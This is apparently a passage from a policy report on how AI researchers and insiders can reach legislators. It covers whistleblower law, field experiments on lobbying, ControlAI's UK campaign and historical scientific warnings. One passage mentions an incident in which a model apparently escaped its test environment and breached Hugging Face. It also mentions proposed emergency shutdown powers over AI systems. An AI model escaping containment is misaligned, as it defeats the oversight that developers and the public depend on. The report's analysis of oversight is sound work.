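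Transformer reports that critics think such fellowships too often have links to the technology industry. Kosar, of the American Enterprise Institute, thinks privately funded fellowships are broadly positive, especially if they persuade skilled people to stay in government. But he asks why Congress relies on the technology industry for experts it could hire itself. A fellow whose next job may be at an AI company has a reason to avoid offending it, even if nobody asks her to. Congress could reduce this problem by paying for more permanent posts, as it did when it had the Office of Technology Assessment.

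A scientific academy offers more authority but works slowly. In the US, Congress or a federal agency requests and pays for a study from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. The academies then appoint a panel, screen its members for conflicts of interest and send the draft to outside reviewers. A study often takes a year and a half, long enough for the time horizon to double about four times at METR's rate. The panel also has to agree on a text, so it will soften the warning of a member who is more worried than the others. Agreement makes the report harder for legislators to dismiss as one person's opinion, but reaching it may remove the part that would have surprised them.

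Standing advisory groups can respond sooner because the government has already chosen their members. Canada has about a dozen AI experts who report to policymakers regularly. In the UK, the science and technology department's fellowships bring people from industry into the public sector for a year. But these experts, too, mainly advise ministers and civil servants rather than legislators.

### Open letters and the press

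Researchers can publish an open letter without an invitation from legislators. The organisers choose the wording and whom to ask to sign, and journalists decide whether to cover it. A legislator receives a short claim with a list of names. To attract many signatures, the claim has to be acceptable to people who disagree about the details. The letter therefore shows that many qualified people share a concern, but it usually omits the evidence that persuaded each of them.

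Other people can keep using the letter long after news coverage ends. For example, ControlAI's statement for parliamentarians opens by citing the 2023 appeal on extinction risk, so a researcher who signed that appeal may have influenced a British MP three years later without contacting him.

An individual's public statements reach legislators in much the same way, but with less control over the message. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation alarmed Congress, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. His post had over 115 million views by the time Axios' *Scoop* reported on what he had lost by leaving. No letter or briefing reaches an audience of that size. A member whose voters have seen the post will ask her staff about it, and staff who had no time for AI will quickly have to make some.

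Journalists can change a warning as they shorten it. Axios quotes Coxon as writing that the people who build AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", while WLRN quotes him as saying this could happen "in a decade". The first means by about 2030 and the second by 2036. A legislator who wanted to test Coxon's forecast would have to read the original post to find out which he meant.

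### What insiders risk

Insiders know about systems that nobody else has used, but they are the least free to tell legislators about them. Most have signed confidentiality agreements, which forbid them to reveal trade secrets and other internal information. A researcher can usually say that she is worried about a model, but she may not be able to share the recent test results a legislator would need to judge whether the worry is reasonable.

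Non-disparagement agreements forbid criticism of the company even if it reveals no secret. AI companies also pay employees partly in equity, a stake in the company earned over time. At a fast-growing AI company, this equity can be worth far more than a year's salary, and a private company can often restrict when holders may sell it. The company a researcher wants to criticise may therefore control most of her savings.

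The best-known dispute over these terms began at OpenAI in 2024. The company asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and those who refused could lose their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on the *AI 2027* scenario, refused. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he risked nearly $2 million.

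In May 2024 the news site Vox reported the terms of the agreements. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the clause. OpenAI then told former employees it would not enforce the agreements. Kokotajlo had given up the money without knowing this would happen. OpenAI changed its terms because of press coverage, which an employee at a less famous company might not have received.

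In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Kokotajlo was one of them, and some of the others signed anonymously. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

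- Companies would not use agreements or the threat of lost equity to stop people from criticising them over risks.
- Employees could report risks anonymously to the company's board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
- Current and former employees could discuss risks openly as long as they protected trade secrets.
- If the other channels failed, companies would not punish people who made confidential information about risks public.

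The fourth channel was the most controversial because it would let an employee decide that the others had failed. If she were wrong, she might publish details that helped a competitor or a hacker. But without a last resort, a company could keep a serious danger secret by taking a long time to investigate it.

Coxon's case shows that speaking out can cost a researcher money even without such an agreement. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing more to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. He still has a financial interest in the industry because he holds equity in OpenAI, where he worked before Anthropic, but his warning seems more likely to harm that interest than to help it.

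Employees who stay can lose their jobs, and outsiders often can't tell why. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal was unrelated to the issues she had raised. She denies discriminating against him. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case. The executive's coworkers may become more cautious whether or not OpenAI's explanation is true.

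### What whistleblower laws cover

An insider can also take evidence to a legislator or regulator as a whistleblower. She might contact the office of a member of Congress or the staff of a congressional committee that oversees the subject. If the staff find her credible, the committee can demand documents from the company, which the signers of an open letter can't do. The attempt may fail because the staff can't judge the technical claim, because another committee is responsible for the subject, or because the company did nothing illegal.

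US law poorly protects private employees who warn of a danger that doesn't involve lawbreaking. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only if they work for the government. Most protections for private employees apply to reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. State laws mostly protect reports of illegal acts, and Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception. Federal trade secrets law lets people give a trade secret to an official in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law.

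Suppose that before the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, an OpenAI employee had realised that the model might escape its test environment and had told a government agency. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether the law would have protected her. She might have been right about the danger but unable to name a law that OpenAI had broken.

A bill in Congress would close much of this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025. It would protect AI workers who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken the law. They could report it inside the company or to the government, including Congress. An employment contract could not force them to take a later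 dispute to private arbitration.

Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) adds that workers would have six years to file a claim, compared with three under the law for government employees. The bill offers no reward, whereas the Securities and Exchange Commission can pay people who report securities fraud. A researcher who leaves and gives up millions in equity to speak would therefore get help if her employer retaliated, but no compensation for the lost equity.

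The bill would have done little for Coxon. He resigned voluntarily, and told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners later. This forecast about an industry would be hard to describe as a specific danger at one company. He also made it on social media, while the bill protects reports to employers and officials. Even a good whistleblower law would leave many of the broadest warnings about AI unprotected.

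The bill has wide support but has made little progress. It is controlled by the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions, not by Senator Chuck Grassley's committee. Twenty-two groups wrote to the health committee's chairman in favour of the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment extends the protections to contractors, though Legal 500 says the original bill already covers them. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which works only if no senator objects. That bill was still pending in November, and Congress had not finished the defence bill by 1 December.

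The House version has been with the Education and Workforce Committee since May 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the committee had not held a markup, the meeting where members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full House. Both versions expire in early January unless Congress passes them. Lieu, who cosponsors the House version, joins the Democratic leadership that month and could help revive it.

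California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, already protects some employees of frontier developers who report dangers to their employer or to the authorities. But the danger has to be catastrophic, meaning one that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An employee who foresaw that a model would break into a hospital's records and cause $50 million in damage might not qualify. She would have a better case under the federal bill, because courts have not interpreted "substantial and specific danger" as requiring a catastrophe.

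SB 53 also covers fewer people than its supporters wanted. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. The final text protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models may have no such responsibility, although she could be the first to notice something alarming.

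In the EU, dangerous conduct by an AI company is more likely to be illegal. The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws, including, since August 2026, the AI Act. That act requires companies that offer the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a company that ignores such a risk may be breaking the law. The directive also covers some public disclosures, for example when the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. Member states apply it through their own laws, and it offers little protection to a researcher employed in California.

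The UK protects workers who report a reasonable belief that someone's health or safety is in danger, even if no law has been broken. An MP is one of the people they can report it to. An employee of Google DeepMind in London may therefore be able to warn a legislator more safely than a colleague in California who has seen the same test result.

### Choosing a route

An academic with no confidentiality agreement can start by meeting the legislator's staffer who covers technology, which takes little effort and can lead to a briefing or an invitation to testify. An insider should get legal advice before she shares anything her employer might consider secret. If she can't reveal her evidence, she can still explain published results, help staffers write questions for her employer, or support a proposal to give outside testers access to the same evidence.

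| Route | Cost to the researcher | Gatekeeper | Publicity | Kind of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, email or call | Minutes | Intern or legislative correspondent | None | Adds to a count; occasionally leads to a call |
| Meeting with a staffer | Hours | Legislative assistant | None | Shapes a memo or the wording of a bill |
| Private briefing | Days, with follow-up | Member, colleague or host organisation | Low | Explains the issue to the member and answers objections |
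| Written evidence | Days | Committee staff | Public if the committee publishes it | Gives a report something to cite |
| Testimony | Days or weeks | Committee chair or senior minority member | High | Puts a claim on the record |
| Open letter | Minutes to sign, months to organise | Organisers, then journalists | High | Shows how many experts share a concern |
| Fellowship or job | A year or more, often at lower pay | Programme and host office | Low | Advises on daily decisions |
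| Academy or advisory body | Months | The body and whoever commissions it | Moderate | Gives official weight to an agreed view |
| Whistleblower disclosure | Possibly job, equity and legal fees | Committee staff or regulator | None at first | Can start an investigation |
| Public statement | From nothing to a career | Journalists and social media users | Very high | Makes members respond to voters and reporters |

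## Does contact with legislators change what they do?

Contact with legislators sometimes changes what they do, but political scientists have shown this mainly for small state bills that the parties weren't fighting over. The results also depend on which action a study measures. A legislator might open an email about AI, grant a meeting, sign a statement, or sponsor or vote for a bill. Each step takes more of her time than the last or ties her more closely to a position, and she can take one without taking the next.

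The best evidence comes from field experiments in which researchers choose at random which legislators to contact. The contacted and uncontacted groups should then be similar in other ways, such as their prior interest in the subject. If the contacted group later votes differently by more than chance would explain, the contact probably caused the difference.

### Clicks and replies

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) describes an experiment about AI in which the researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others gave expert information and a fact sheet. The control emails only introduced the think tank and linked to its website. Every email also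 stressed either economic and international competition or social and ethical effects. Schiff and Schiff recorded whether anyone in the office clicked a link, or registered for or attended a webinar for legislators that December.

Expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34% compared with the control emails, but the difference between the two is too small to show that stories work better. These increases are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the control email, 128 would have responded to expert information and 134 to a story. The choice of theme made no clear difference in either party. A researcher can therefore start with a story or a finding, whichever she explains better.

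Legislators in states that had not yet passed any AI laws engaged more, and so did legislatures with more staff and longer sessions. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma in the second finding, because the legislatures with the least access to information are the hardest to reach by email.

A click shows only that someone, possibly an intern, was curious. The control email linked to an organisation's website, which many people would find less tempting than a story or a fact sheet, so the difference in links may explain part of the increase. Schiff and Schiff sent emails about competition and ethics, which legislators already knew from other subjects, and didn't test warnings about superintelligence or how fast AI was improving.

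A reply is also weak evidence of influence. For *The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation* (2023), Kreps and Kriner sent more than 30,000 emails to over 7,000 state legislators, some written by students and the rest by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The reply rate for the machine-written emails was less than two percentage points lower. The staff who replied either couldn't tell the difference or didn't try. One person can now send every legislator in the country a different letter in an afternoon. If staffers come to assume that a machine wrote most of their mail, letters from real people will count for less, and researchers will depend more on phone calls and meetings.

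### Getting a meeting

Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested who gets to meet a member of Congress. In the summer of 2013, the liberal group CREDO Action asked 191 House offices for a half-hour meeting about a bill to ban a chemical. The representatives all belonged to the same party, and none had cosponsored the bill. About a dozen CREDO members near each office were willing to attend, and all had donated to political campaigns. The emails described the attendees as "local campaign donors" to 64 randomly chosen offices and as "local constituents" to the other 127.

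| Most senior person who agreed to meet them | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Deputy chief of staff, legislative director or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone in the office | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Offices were about equally likely to have someone meet the group whether or not the email mentioned donors, but groups described as including donors met more senior people. A member or chief of staff met the group in 8 of the 64 offices whose email mentioned donors, and in 3 of the other 127. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, but with so few of these meetings, the true ratio could be much lower or higher than five to one. The emails didn't mention donations to the representative's own campaign, so someone who had given to it might get even better access. The word "donors" may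 also have made the whole group seem more committed to the issue.

The middle column is fairly encouraging for a researcher who has never given to a campaign. CREDO sent each office at most two emails and never phoned, yet more than four in ten offices granted a meeting, usually with a legislative assistant or someone who worked in the district. But each request came from a dozen voters, so one researcher might do worse.

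Kalla and Broockman can't say whether the meetings changed anyone's mind. Only nine more representatives cosponsored the bill during the study. The same share did so in both groups, and several of the nine had never answered the request for a meeting.

### Changing a vote

A few messages from voters can change how state legislators vote. In an experiment published in 2009, the political scientist Daniel Bergan studied a campaign for smoke-free workplaces in which constituents emailed randomly chosen New Hampshire legislators. He estimated that the emails raised support on critical votes by 20 percentage points, according to MSUToday's *Ask the expert*. Each of these legislators received about three emails, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, a review by a supporter of such campaigns. A New Hampshire representative has some 3,000 constituents, so emails from the same share of a US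 House district would number about 760. Clear effects found in small experiments also tend to be overestimates, because such experiments would probably miss a modest effect.

A second experiment by Bergan, with Rick Cole, found a smaller effect. In 2011, a coalition in Michigan wanted a law requiring public schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. A consulting firm phoned voters, described the bill, and connected those who agreed to their legislator's office. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) reports that legislators chosen for these calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill in the final vote. Different legislators were meant to receive 22, 33 or 65 calls, and the effect was no larger for those assigned more calls. State legislators seldom hear from voters about a minor bill, so they may learn all they want to know from the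 first few calls.

Bergan warns that the effect would presumably be smaller on a well-known and divisive issue. The Michigan bill got little press coverage, and the parties had no clear positions on it. AI was similar in 2021, but since then the parties in Congress have taken sides and voters have started citing AI as a reason for their vote. Members of Congress also hear from far more people than Michigan legislators do. They typically received 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013, so 22 calls would hardly stand out.

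*Writing Your Representatives* nevertheless uses the two experiments to estimate how many messages a campaign would need to change the outcome of one vote. It estimates about 17,000 for Michigan's legislature and 2.2 million for Congress, with a 90% range of 810,000 to 17 million for Congress. The author calculated the figure for Congress by scaling up the Michigan figure by population, then doubling it because Congress attracts more attention. No experiment on Congress supports this extrapolation. The calculation also assumes that every message has the same effect, although Bergan and Cole found that calls beyond the first 22 made no detectable difference. If they are right, a campaign should spread its callers over as many districts as it can.

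Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in the summer of 2008. They gave a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts, and these legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote as their constituents wanted.

Coppock (2015) argued in *Information Spillovers* that the true effect was about twice as large, because legislators had passed the results on to colleagues with similar politics. A year later, he found that his code had mistakenly treated every legislator as equally close to every other. In a correction under the same title, Coppock (2016) withdrew the claim that information had spread. The original result for the legislators who received the survey still stands.

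The New Mexico experiment suggests that advocates could influence legislators' votes on AI by showing them their constituents' opinions, without explaining the technology. ControlAI already does something similar when it tells British parliamentarians about a YouGov poll in which 87% of respondents wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. A poll of the member's own constituency would be closer to what Butler and Nickerson tested. It might persuade a member to vote for safety rules, but it might not change how capable they expect AI to become.

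### Who delivers the information

A short explanation of a bill can also win it supporters, especially if it comes from inside the legislature. In 2014 Adam Zelizer, then a doctoral student, persuaded the veterans' caucus of a southern state legislature to take him on as an unpaid intern starting early the next year. In an interview with Grossmann (2022), *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, he says he prepared one-page reports on 16 bills, chose four at random for each of about 75 legislators, and spent about 15 minutes discussing them.

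He could then compare how often legislators cosponsored the bills he had explained to them with how often they cosponsored the others. Zelizer reported in 2018 that explaining a bill to 20 legislators gained it about one more cosponsor, an increase of five percentage points on a base of nearly 10%. Cosponsors support a bill publicly, but that doesn't secure the money for it. One of the bills, which would have stopped students in military training from running out of scholarship money before they graduated, failed because the state would have had to pay for it.

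In 2016 Zelizer repeated the experiment and looked for effects on legislators who shared an office with someone he had briefed. For every five legislators whom a briefing persuaded, about three office mates followed. Their assistants sat in one room and talked all day, so news of a bill spread easily. Christian Fong, the other political scientist in Grossmann's programme, found a similar pattern in Congress, though without an experiment. When a member joined a committee mid-session, the colleagues who usually cosponsored that member's bills voted with the member about four more times per session. Informing one member can therefore change more than one vote, at least on subjects where the others have no firm view.

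The 2016 experiment also tested whether it matters who gives the briefing. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, randomly assigned 29 legislators to a briefing from a caucus staffer, 24 to one from an outside advocate, and 28 to no briefing. The advocate was a disabled veteran and former intern whom many legislators knew. Both men gave the same information in person, and each met at least 86% of his assigned legislators. The staffer's briefings raised cosponsorship by about four percentage points, while the advocate's had no detectable effect.

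Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators are cautious about information from lobbyists and may find nonpartisan staff more credible. That is plausible, but they compared only one lobbyist with one staffer. Zelizer's interview implies that he was the staffer, so the difference could reflect his skill or his year of practice in the same building. The uncorrected gap was more than ten points because the staffer was assigned, by chance, two bills that were popular anyway.

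Camp and colleagues also ran three experiments in a northeastern state, in which professional lobbyists for higher education tried to get legislators to post their support on Twitter. In the first, a private college's lobbyist emailed research summaries on two budget items to a randomly chosen subset of 210 legislators. A year later he repeated this with 206 legislators and also sent the summaries by post. In the third, the president of a trade association emailed some of 196 legislators about student aid. None had a detectable effect, and in the third no legislators posted anything, whether or not they had been emailed.

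These three results are weaker evidence about lobbying than the title suggests. Twitter posts in support were so rare that a small effect would have been hard to detect, and the proposals were largely finished by then. Camp and colleagues acknowledge that lobbyists may have more influence while someone is still deciding what goes into a bill. They also cite an experiment in which lobbyists changed legislators' positions by taking their staff to dinner, but not by meeting them in the capitol building. A researcher who sends one email to a legislator she has never met is in a weaker position than most of these lobbyists were.

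### Researchers who answer a need

Two experiments directly tested contact with researchers or their findings. Crowley and colleagues (2021), in *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, worked with about 100 offices in the US Congress and more than 200 researchers on child and family policy. They randomly assigned some of the offices and researchers to a programme that prepared researchers to work with Congress and matched them with offices interested in their subject. Afterwards, the offices in the programme placed more value on research as a way to understand issues and used it more in the bills they introduced.

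This experiment is the closest to what many AI researchers hope to do, because it involved real scientists and the US Congress. But the offices knew they were in the programme and may have praised research partly out of politeness. The language of their bills is better evidence, although a bill that refers to research can still be a bad bill or fail in committee. The programme also started from what an office was already working on, whereas a researcher with a warning usually wants to raise something she thinks the office has overlooked.

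The other experiment, reported in *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort and colleagues, 2021), involved 2,150 Brazilian municipalities and measured changes in policy as well as beliefs. Mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of studies, cared more about studies with large samples, and changed their beliefs when they heard the findings. In a separate test, some mayors learned of research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Their municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

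A mayor can order a cheap reminder letter that brings in money without anyone else's agreement, whereas a legislator who wants independent tests of frontier models needs hundreds of colleagues to agree, and some of the companies that would have to pay for the tests will lobby against her. The first Brazilian result is more relevant to underestimation, because Hjort and colleagues measured what mayors believed before and after seeing the evidence. Nobody has yet measured legislators' forecasts of AI in this way.

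### ControlAI's campaign in the UK

ControlAI has tried to persuade more legislators about AI than any of these researchers tried to brief, but it had no control group. By May 2025, one in three of the British parliamentarians it had met supported its statement on extinction risk. García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings by February 2026. By 5 May that year, the statement had 125 supporters, 93 in Westminster and 32 in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

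The last figures come from a post on the Effective Altruism Forum in which lgonza and a co-author compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. They disclose as a potential conflict of interest that they both belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped found, and that ControlAI had the chance to comment on a draft. They conclude that ControlAI recruited parliamentarians at or near the fastest rate in their sample and with fewer resources, and that more money for its work would be well spent.

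Their own figures support a more modest conclusion:

| Campaign | What politicians did | Supporters | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signed the AI statement | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months |
| Zero Hour | Backed a climate and nature bill | 246 parliamentarians | About 5.5 years |
| People's Pledge | Backed a referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | About 12 months |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | Signed a motion for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years |
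| Results UK | Joined parliamentary groups | At least 375 parliamentarians | 40 years |

ControlAI gained about eight supporters a month, more than twice as many as Zero Hour, the campaign that lgonza considers most similar. But only about half of ControlAI's Westminster supporters are MPs, so it gained roughly three MPs a month, compared with about seven for the People's Pledge and nearly ten for the Big Ask. The figure of eight a month covers sixteen months from December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings to September. Counting from September lowers ControlAI's rate to about six supporters a month.

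lgonza and the co-author reply that the other campaigns had an easier start. Most of the public already wanted a referendum on the EU when the People's Pledge began, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. The Big Ask had a coalition of more than 100 organisations behind it. ControlAI had about three people working on Parliament, no contacts there, and a subject few members had thought about. This is a fair defence, and getting 125 signatures in those conditions is impressive. It still doesn't reveal how many of them ControlAI caused.

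The usual measure of its success is the share of people who sign after a meeting, which had risen to 48.5% by May 2026. This figure leaves out everyone who declined to meet. Suppose a campaign invites a random half of a 1,000-member parliament. Of the 500 members it invites, 80 accept and 40 sign. Among the 500 it doesn't invite, 10 sign anyway because they have read about AI in the news. Half the members who met the campaign signed, but the invitations raised support by six percentage points, from the 2% of uninvited members who signed to 8% of those invited.

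Selection could also explain why the share rose. Supporters who introduced colleagues later in the campaign would naturally have chosen those most likely to agree. The briefings may also have improved. García Martínez herself mentions two outside causes. She thinks sexualised deepfakes made AI's harms harder for politicians to ignore, and that visible progress made the issue feel more urgent.

Briefings can't account for all the signatures. ControlAI held a little over 160 meetings, which would yield about 78 signatures at the 48.5% signing rate. Even if every meeting was with someone who had not yet signed, more than a third of the 125 supporters must have signed without a briefing or before it began. Emails from the public explain only a few of these. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list had sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza and the co-author credit with five to ten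 signatures.

ControlAI could learn much more with little extra work. Before its next campaign, it could randomly split the members it hopes to meet into two equal groups, then invite one group in the spring and the other in the autumn. The difference between the groups at the end of the summer would show the effect of the invitations. Some members still waiting for an invitation might sign because a colleague had, which would make the effect look too small.

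### What a signature leads to

A parliamentarian risks little by signing the statement. Signers have to defend it if a journalist asks about it, but it doesn't bind them to vote for anything. The statement opens with extinction risk, then praises specialised AI and claims that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. It ends with a call for the UK to deliver "on its promise" of binding regulation, so members of the governing party could sign without asking for much more than their leaders had already offered. Members of the House of Lords risk even less because they don't face voters.

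lgonza and the co-author rate the request as demanding, because a public position on a strange new subject might damage a career. That was more true for the first ten signers than for the last ten, who could point to a hundred colleagues.

Some supporters have done more than sign the statement. On 18 March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment, which he had drafted with help from ControlAI, to a government cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and require the government to report on possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence. Eleven MPs from three parties cosponsored it, which meant backing specific powers, a stronger commitment than the statement required. The Commons had not considered the amendment by the time of the comparison in May.

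Members of the House of Lords discussed superintelligence in two debates in January 2026. García Martínez reports that one was specifically about an international moratorium, and that members repeatedly asked ministers whether they would consider a ban. The debates show that a few members cared enough to spend parliamentary time on the subject and that ministers had to answer in public. But the debates are poor evidence of what the other members think, because a Lords debate needs only a few willing speakers and usually ends without a vote.

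In Canada, one ControlAI employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and lgonza and the co-author say that these meetings led to several hearings on superintelligence. A hearing is a somewhat better sign of interest than a speech, because a committee has to agree to hold it. The timing fits their explanation, but Canadian committees might have taken up the subject anyway, as legislators elsewhere did when AI became front-page news. The hearings let witnesses put warnings on the record but did not commit legislators to supporting a law.

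In the UK, ministers largely decide which bills pass, and ControlAI has had little contact with them. It has briefed the prime minister's office, but official records from October 2024 to December 2025 list at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, compared with about one for ControlAI. A backbencher who raises superintelligence with a minister is therefore often speaking to someone who has heard much more from AI companies than from ControlAI. The gap doesn't prove that anyone has bought influence, since ministers meet companies for many ordinary reasons.

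### Whether to open with extinction

Campaigners disagree about whether to start a conversation with human extinction or with a more familiar risk, such as fraud or cyberattacks. ControlAI collected 125 signatures for a statement containing the word "extinction", although staffers and MPs had told it that nobody would sign one. A milder statement might have attracted more, so this doesn't show that the word helped.

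García Martínez opens with the list of people who signed the 2023 statement. If she began with the claim that AI could cause extinction, a listener would ask how, and she thinks a policy adviser lacks the authority to answer convincingly. Members read down the list, sometimes stop at Bill Gates, and begin to wonder why the people who build AI are worried. She then explains how developers train these systems and why they can't reliably control them. Her results are therefore evidence about the extinction warning combined with famous signatories, and the names may account for most of the effect.

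Whatever the number of signatures, she also favors this approach because a campaigner who talks about fraud to one member and extinction to another will lose the trust of both when they compare notes. A softer message can also win support for the wrong policy. Someone who joins because of deepfakes may want a law on deepfakes and lose interest when the campaign turns to superintelligence.

Some of the evidence on the other side comes from her own meetings. Two thirds of the parliamentarians she had met by May 2025 hadn't signed, and she doesn't break down their reasons. Some were defeatist, and asked how anyone could manage such a powerful technology when governments couldn't even get videos of suicides off the internet. The parliamentarian who asked what he could do about it told her that he could "go home very aware and still not know what to do." The end of humanity may seem too large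 a problem for one member's office, which is used to matters like bus routes. The word could also put people off before a meeting, and those who ignored her emails don't appear in her figures. The senior House Democrat who told Axios that extreme predictions usually damage a person's credibility would probably have ignored such an email.

An experiment by Schiff and Schiff found that legislators responded to ethical concerns about AI as readily as to economic ones, so a researcher doesn't need to present every risk as a threat to growth or a race with China. But a wrongful arrest is a harm that has already happened to a named person, so a legislator can believe it without accepting any forecast.

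An experiment could settle much of this. ControlAI writes to almost every member of a legislature, so it could open a random half of its emails with extinction and the other half with recent cyberattacks by AI agents. It could then count the meetings and signatures from each half, and check a year later which members had spoken or voted on the subject. One opening might well lead to more meetings while the other leads to more members who are still active a year later.

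## How did governments receive earlier scientists' warnings?

The experiments on contact with legislators ended within a few sessions, and none concerned a danger to a whole country. Historical cases cover longer periods and greater dangers, but they have no control group. In five well-known cases since 1939, scientists warned the US government about nuclear weapons, military control of atomic research, genetic engineering, the ozone layer and global warming. Officials usually responded within months, often with a committee or a hearing. Binding national rules took between ten months and about 22 years, and one group of scientists changed nothing. People remember these cases partly because they were dramatic, so the cases can't show how often governments listen to scientists. We can still use them to test the common explanations of why a government acts.

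### Einstein's letter and the British report

In December 1938, two chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus. Physicists soon realised that each split might release neutrons that would split more nuclei, and that a fast enough chain reaction would work as a bomb. In March 1939, George Pegram of Columbia University phoned the US Navy and arranged for the physicist Enrico Fermi to meet its representatives. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official 1945 account, reports that the Navy expressed interest and asked the physicists to keep it informed, but nothing else came of the meeting.

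Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist, persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939. Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of Roosevelt's, delivered it on 11 October. The Library of Congress (2020) attributes the delay to Sachs, who waited until he could present the letter in person because he feared the president might overlook it. *The Manhattan Project*, a US Department of Energy history (Gosling, 2010), attributes it to Roosevelt's preoccupation with events in Europe. Roosevelt was noncommittal when Sachs briefed him, but Sachs convinced him over breakfast the next morning.

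Einstein had little evidence for his warning. He wrote that extremely powerful bombs were "conceivable", and JTA's *Einstein revealed as prime mover in development of atomic bomb* reports Sachs's later testimony that the letter described one arriving by ship and destroying a port. As signs of a German project, Einstein wrote that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czech mines and that a senior German official's son worked at a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American uranium research, in a passage that the Carnegie Endowment (2005) reprints. In 1939 Fermi, a leading nuclear physicist, saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb".

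Roosevelt's response was proportionate to the evidence. On 19 October, Roosevelt (1939) wrote in *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein* that he had convened a board to investigate. The board met two days later and by 1 November had recommended buying four tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide. The Army and Navy provided $6,000 in February 1940. By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen uranium projects for a total of about $300,000, while its radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had a budget of several million dollars.

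A British report had a much larger effect than Einstein's letter. In 1940 Britain had set up a group of scientists, code-named the MAUD Committee, to study whether a bomb was possible. By July 1941 the committee had estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, would be enough for a bomb that an existing aircraft could carry, and that the bomb could be ready in about two years. In an American review that May, the reviewers had expected a bomb no earlier than 1945 and could not say when it would come. In a second review in July, the reviewers could not promise any immediate applications. Neither review gave Vannevar Bush, who ran the American government's wartime research, much reason to ask for more money.

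The British findings almost failed to reach the American scientists who needed them. The physicist Mark Oliphant flew to the US in late August to ask why nobody had replied. As he recalls in the Nuclear Museum's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, he found that Lyman Briggs, the head of the uranium committee, had put the reports in his safe without showing them to the other members. Bush had already received a draft through his London office, so Oliphant's visit probably gave him a greater sense of urgency rather than new information.

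On 9 October 1941 Bush took the British estimate to Roosevelt, who told him to find out as quickly as possible whether the US could build a bomb and what it would cost. A third American review broadly confirmed the British conclusions and estimated that separating enough uranium-235 would cost $50–100 million. Bush's staff heard about the enlarged programme just before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December, and the war then removed most limits on the programme's budget.

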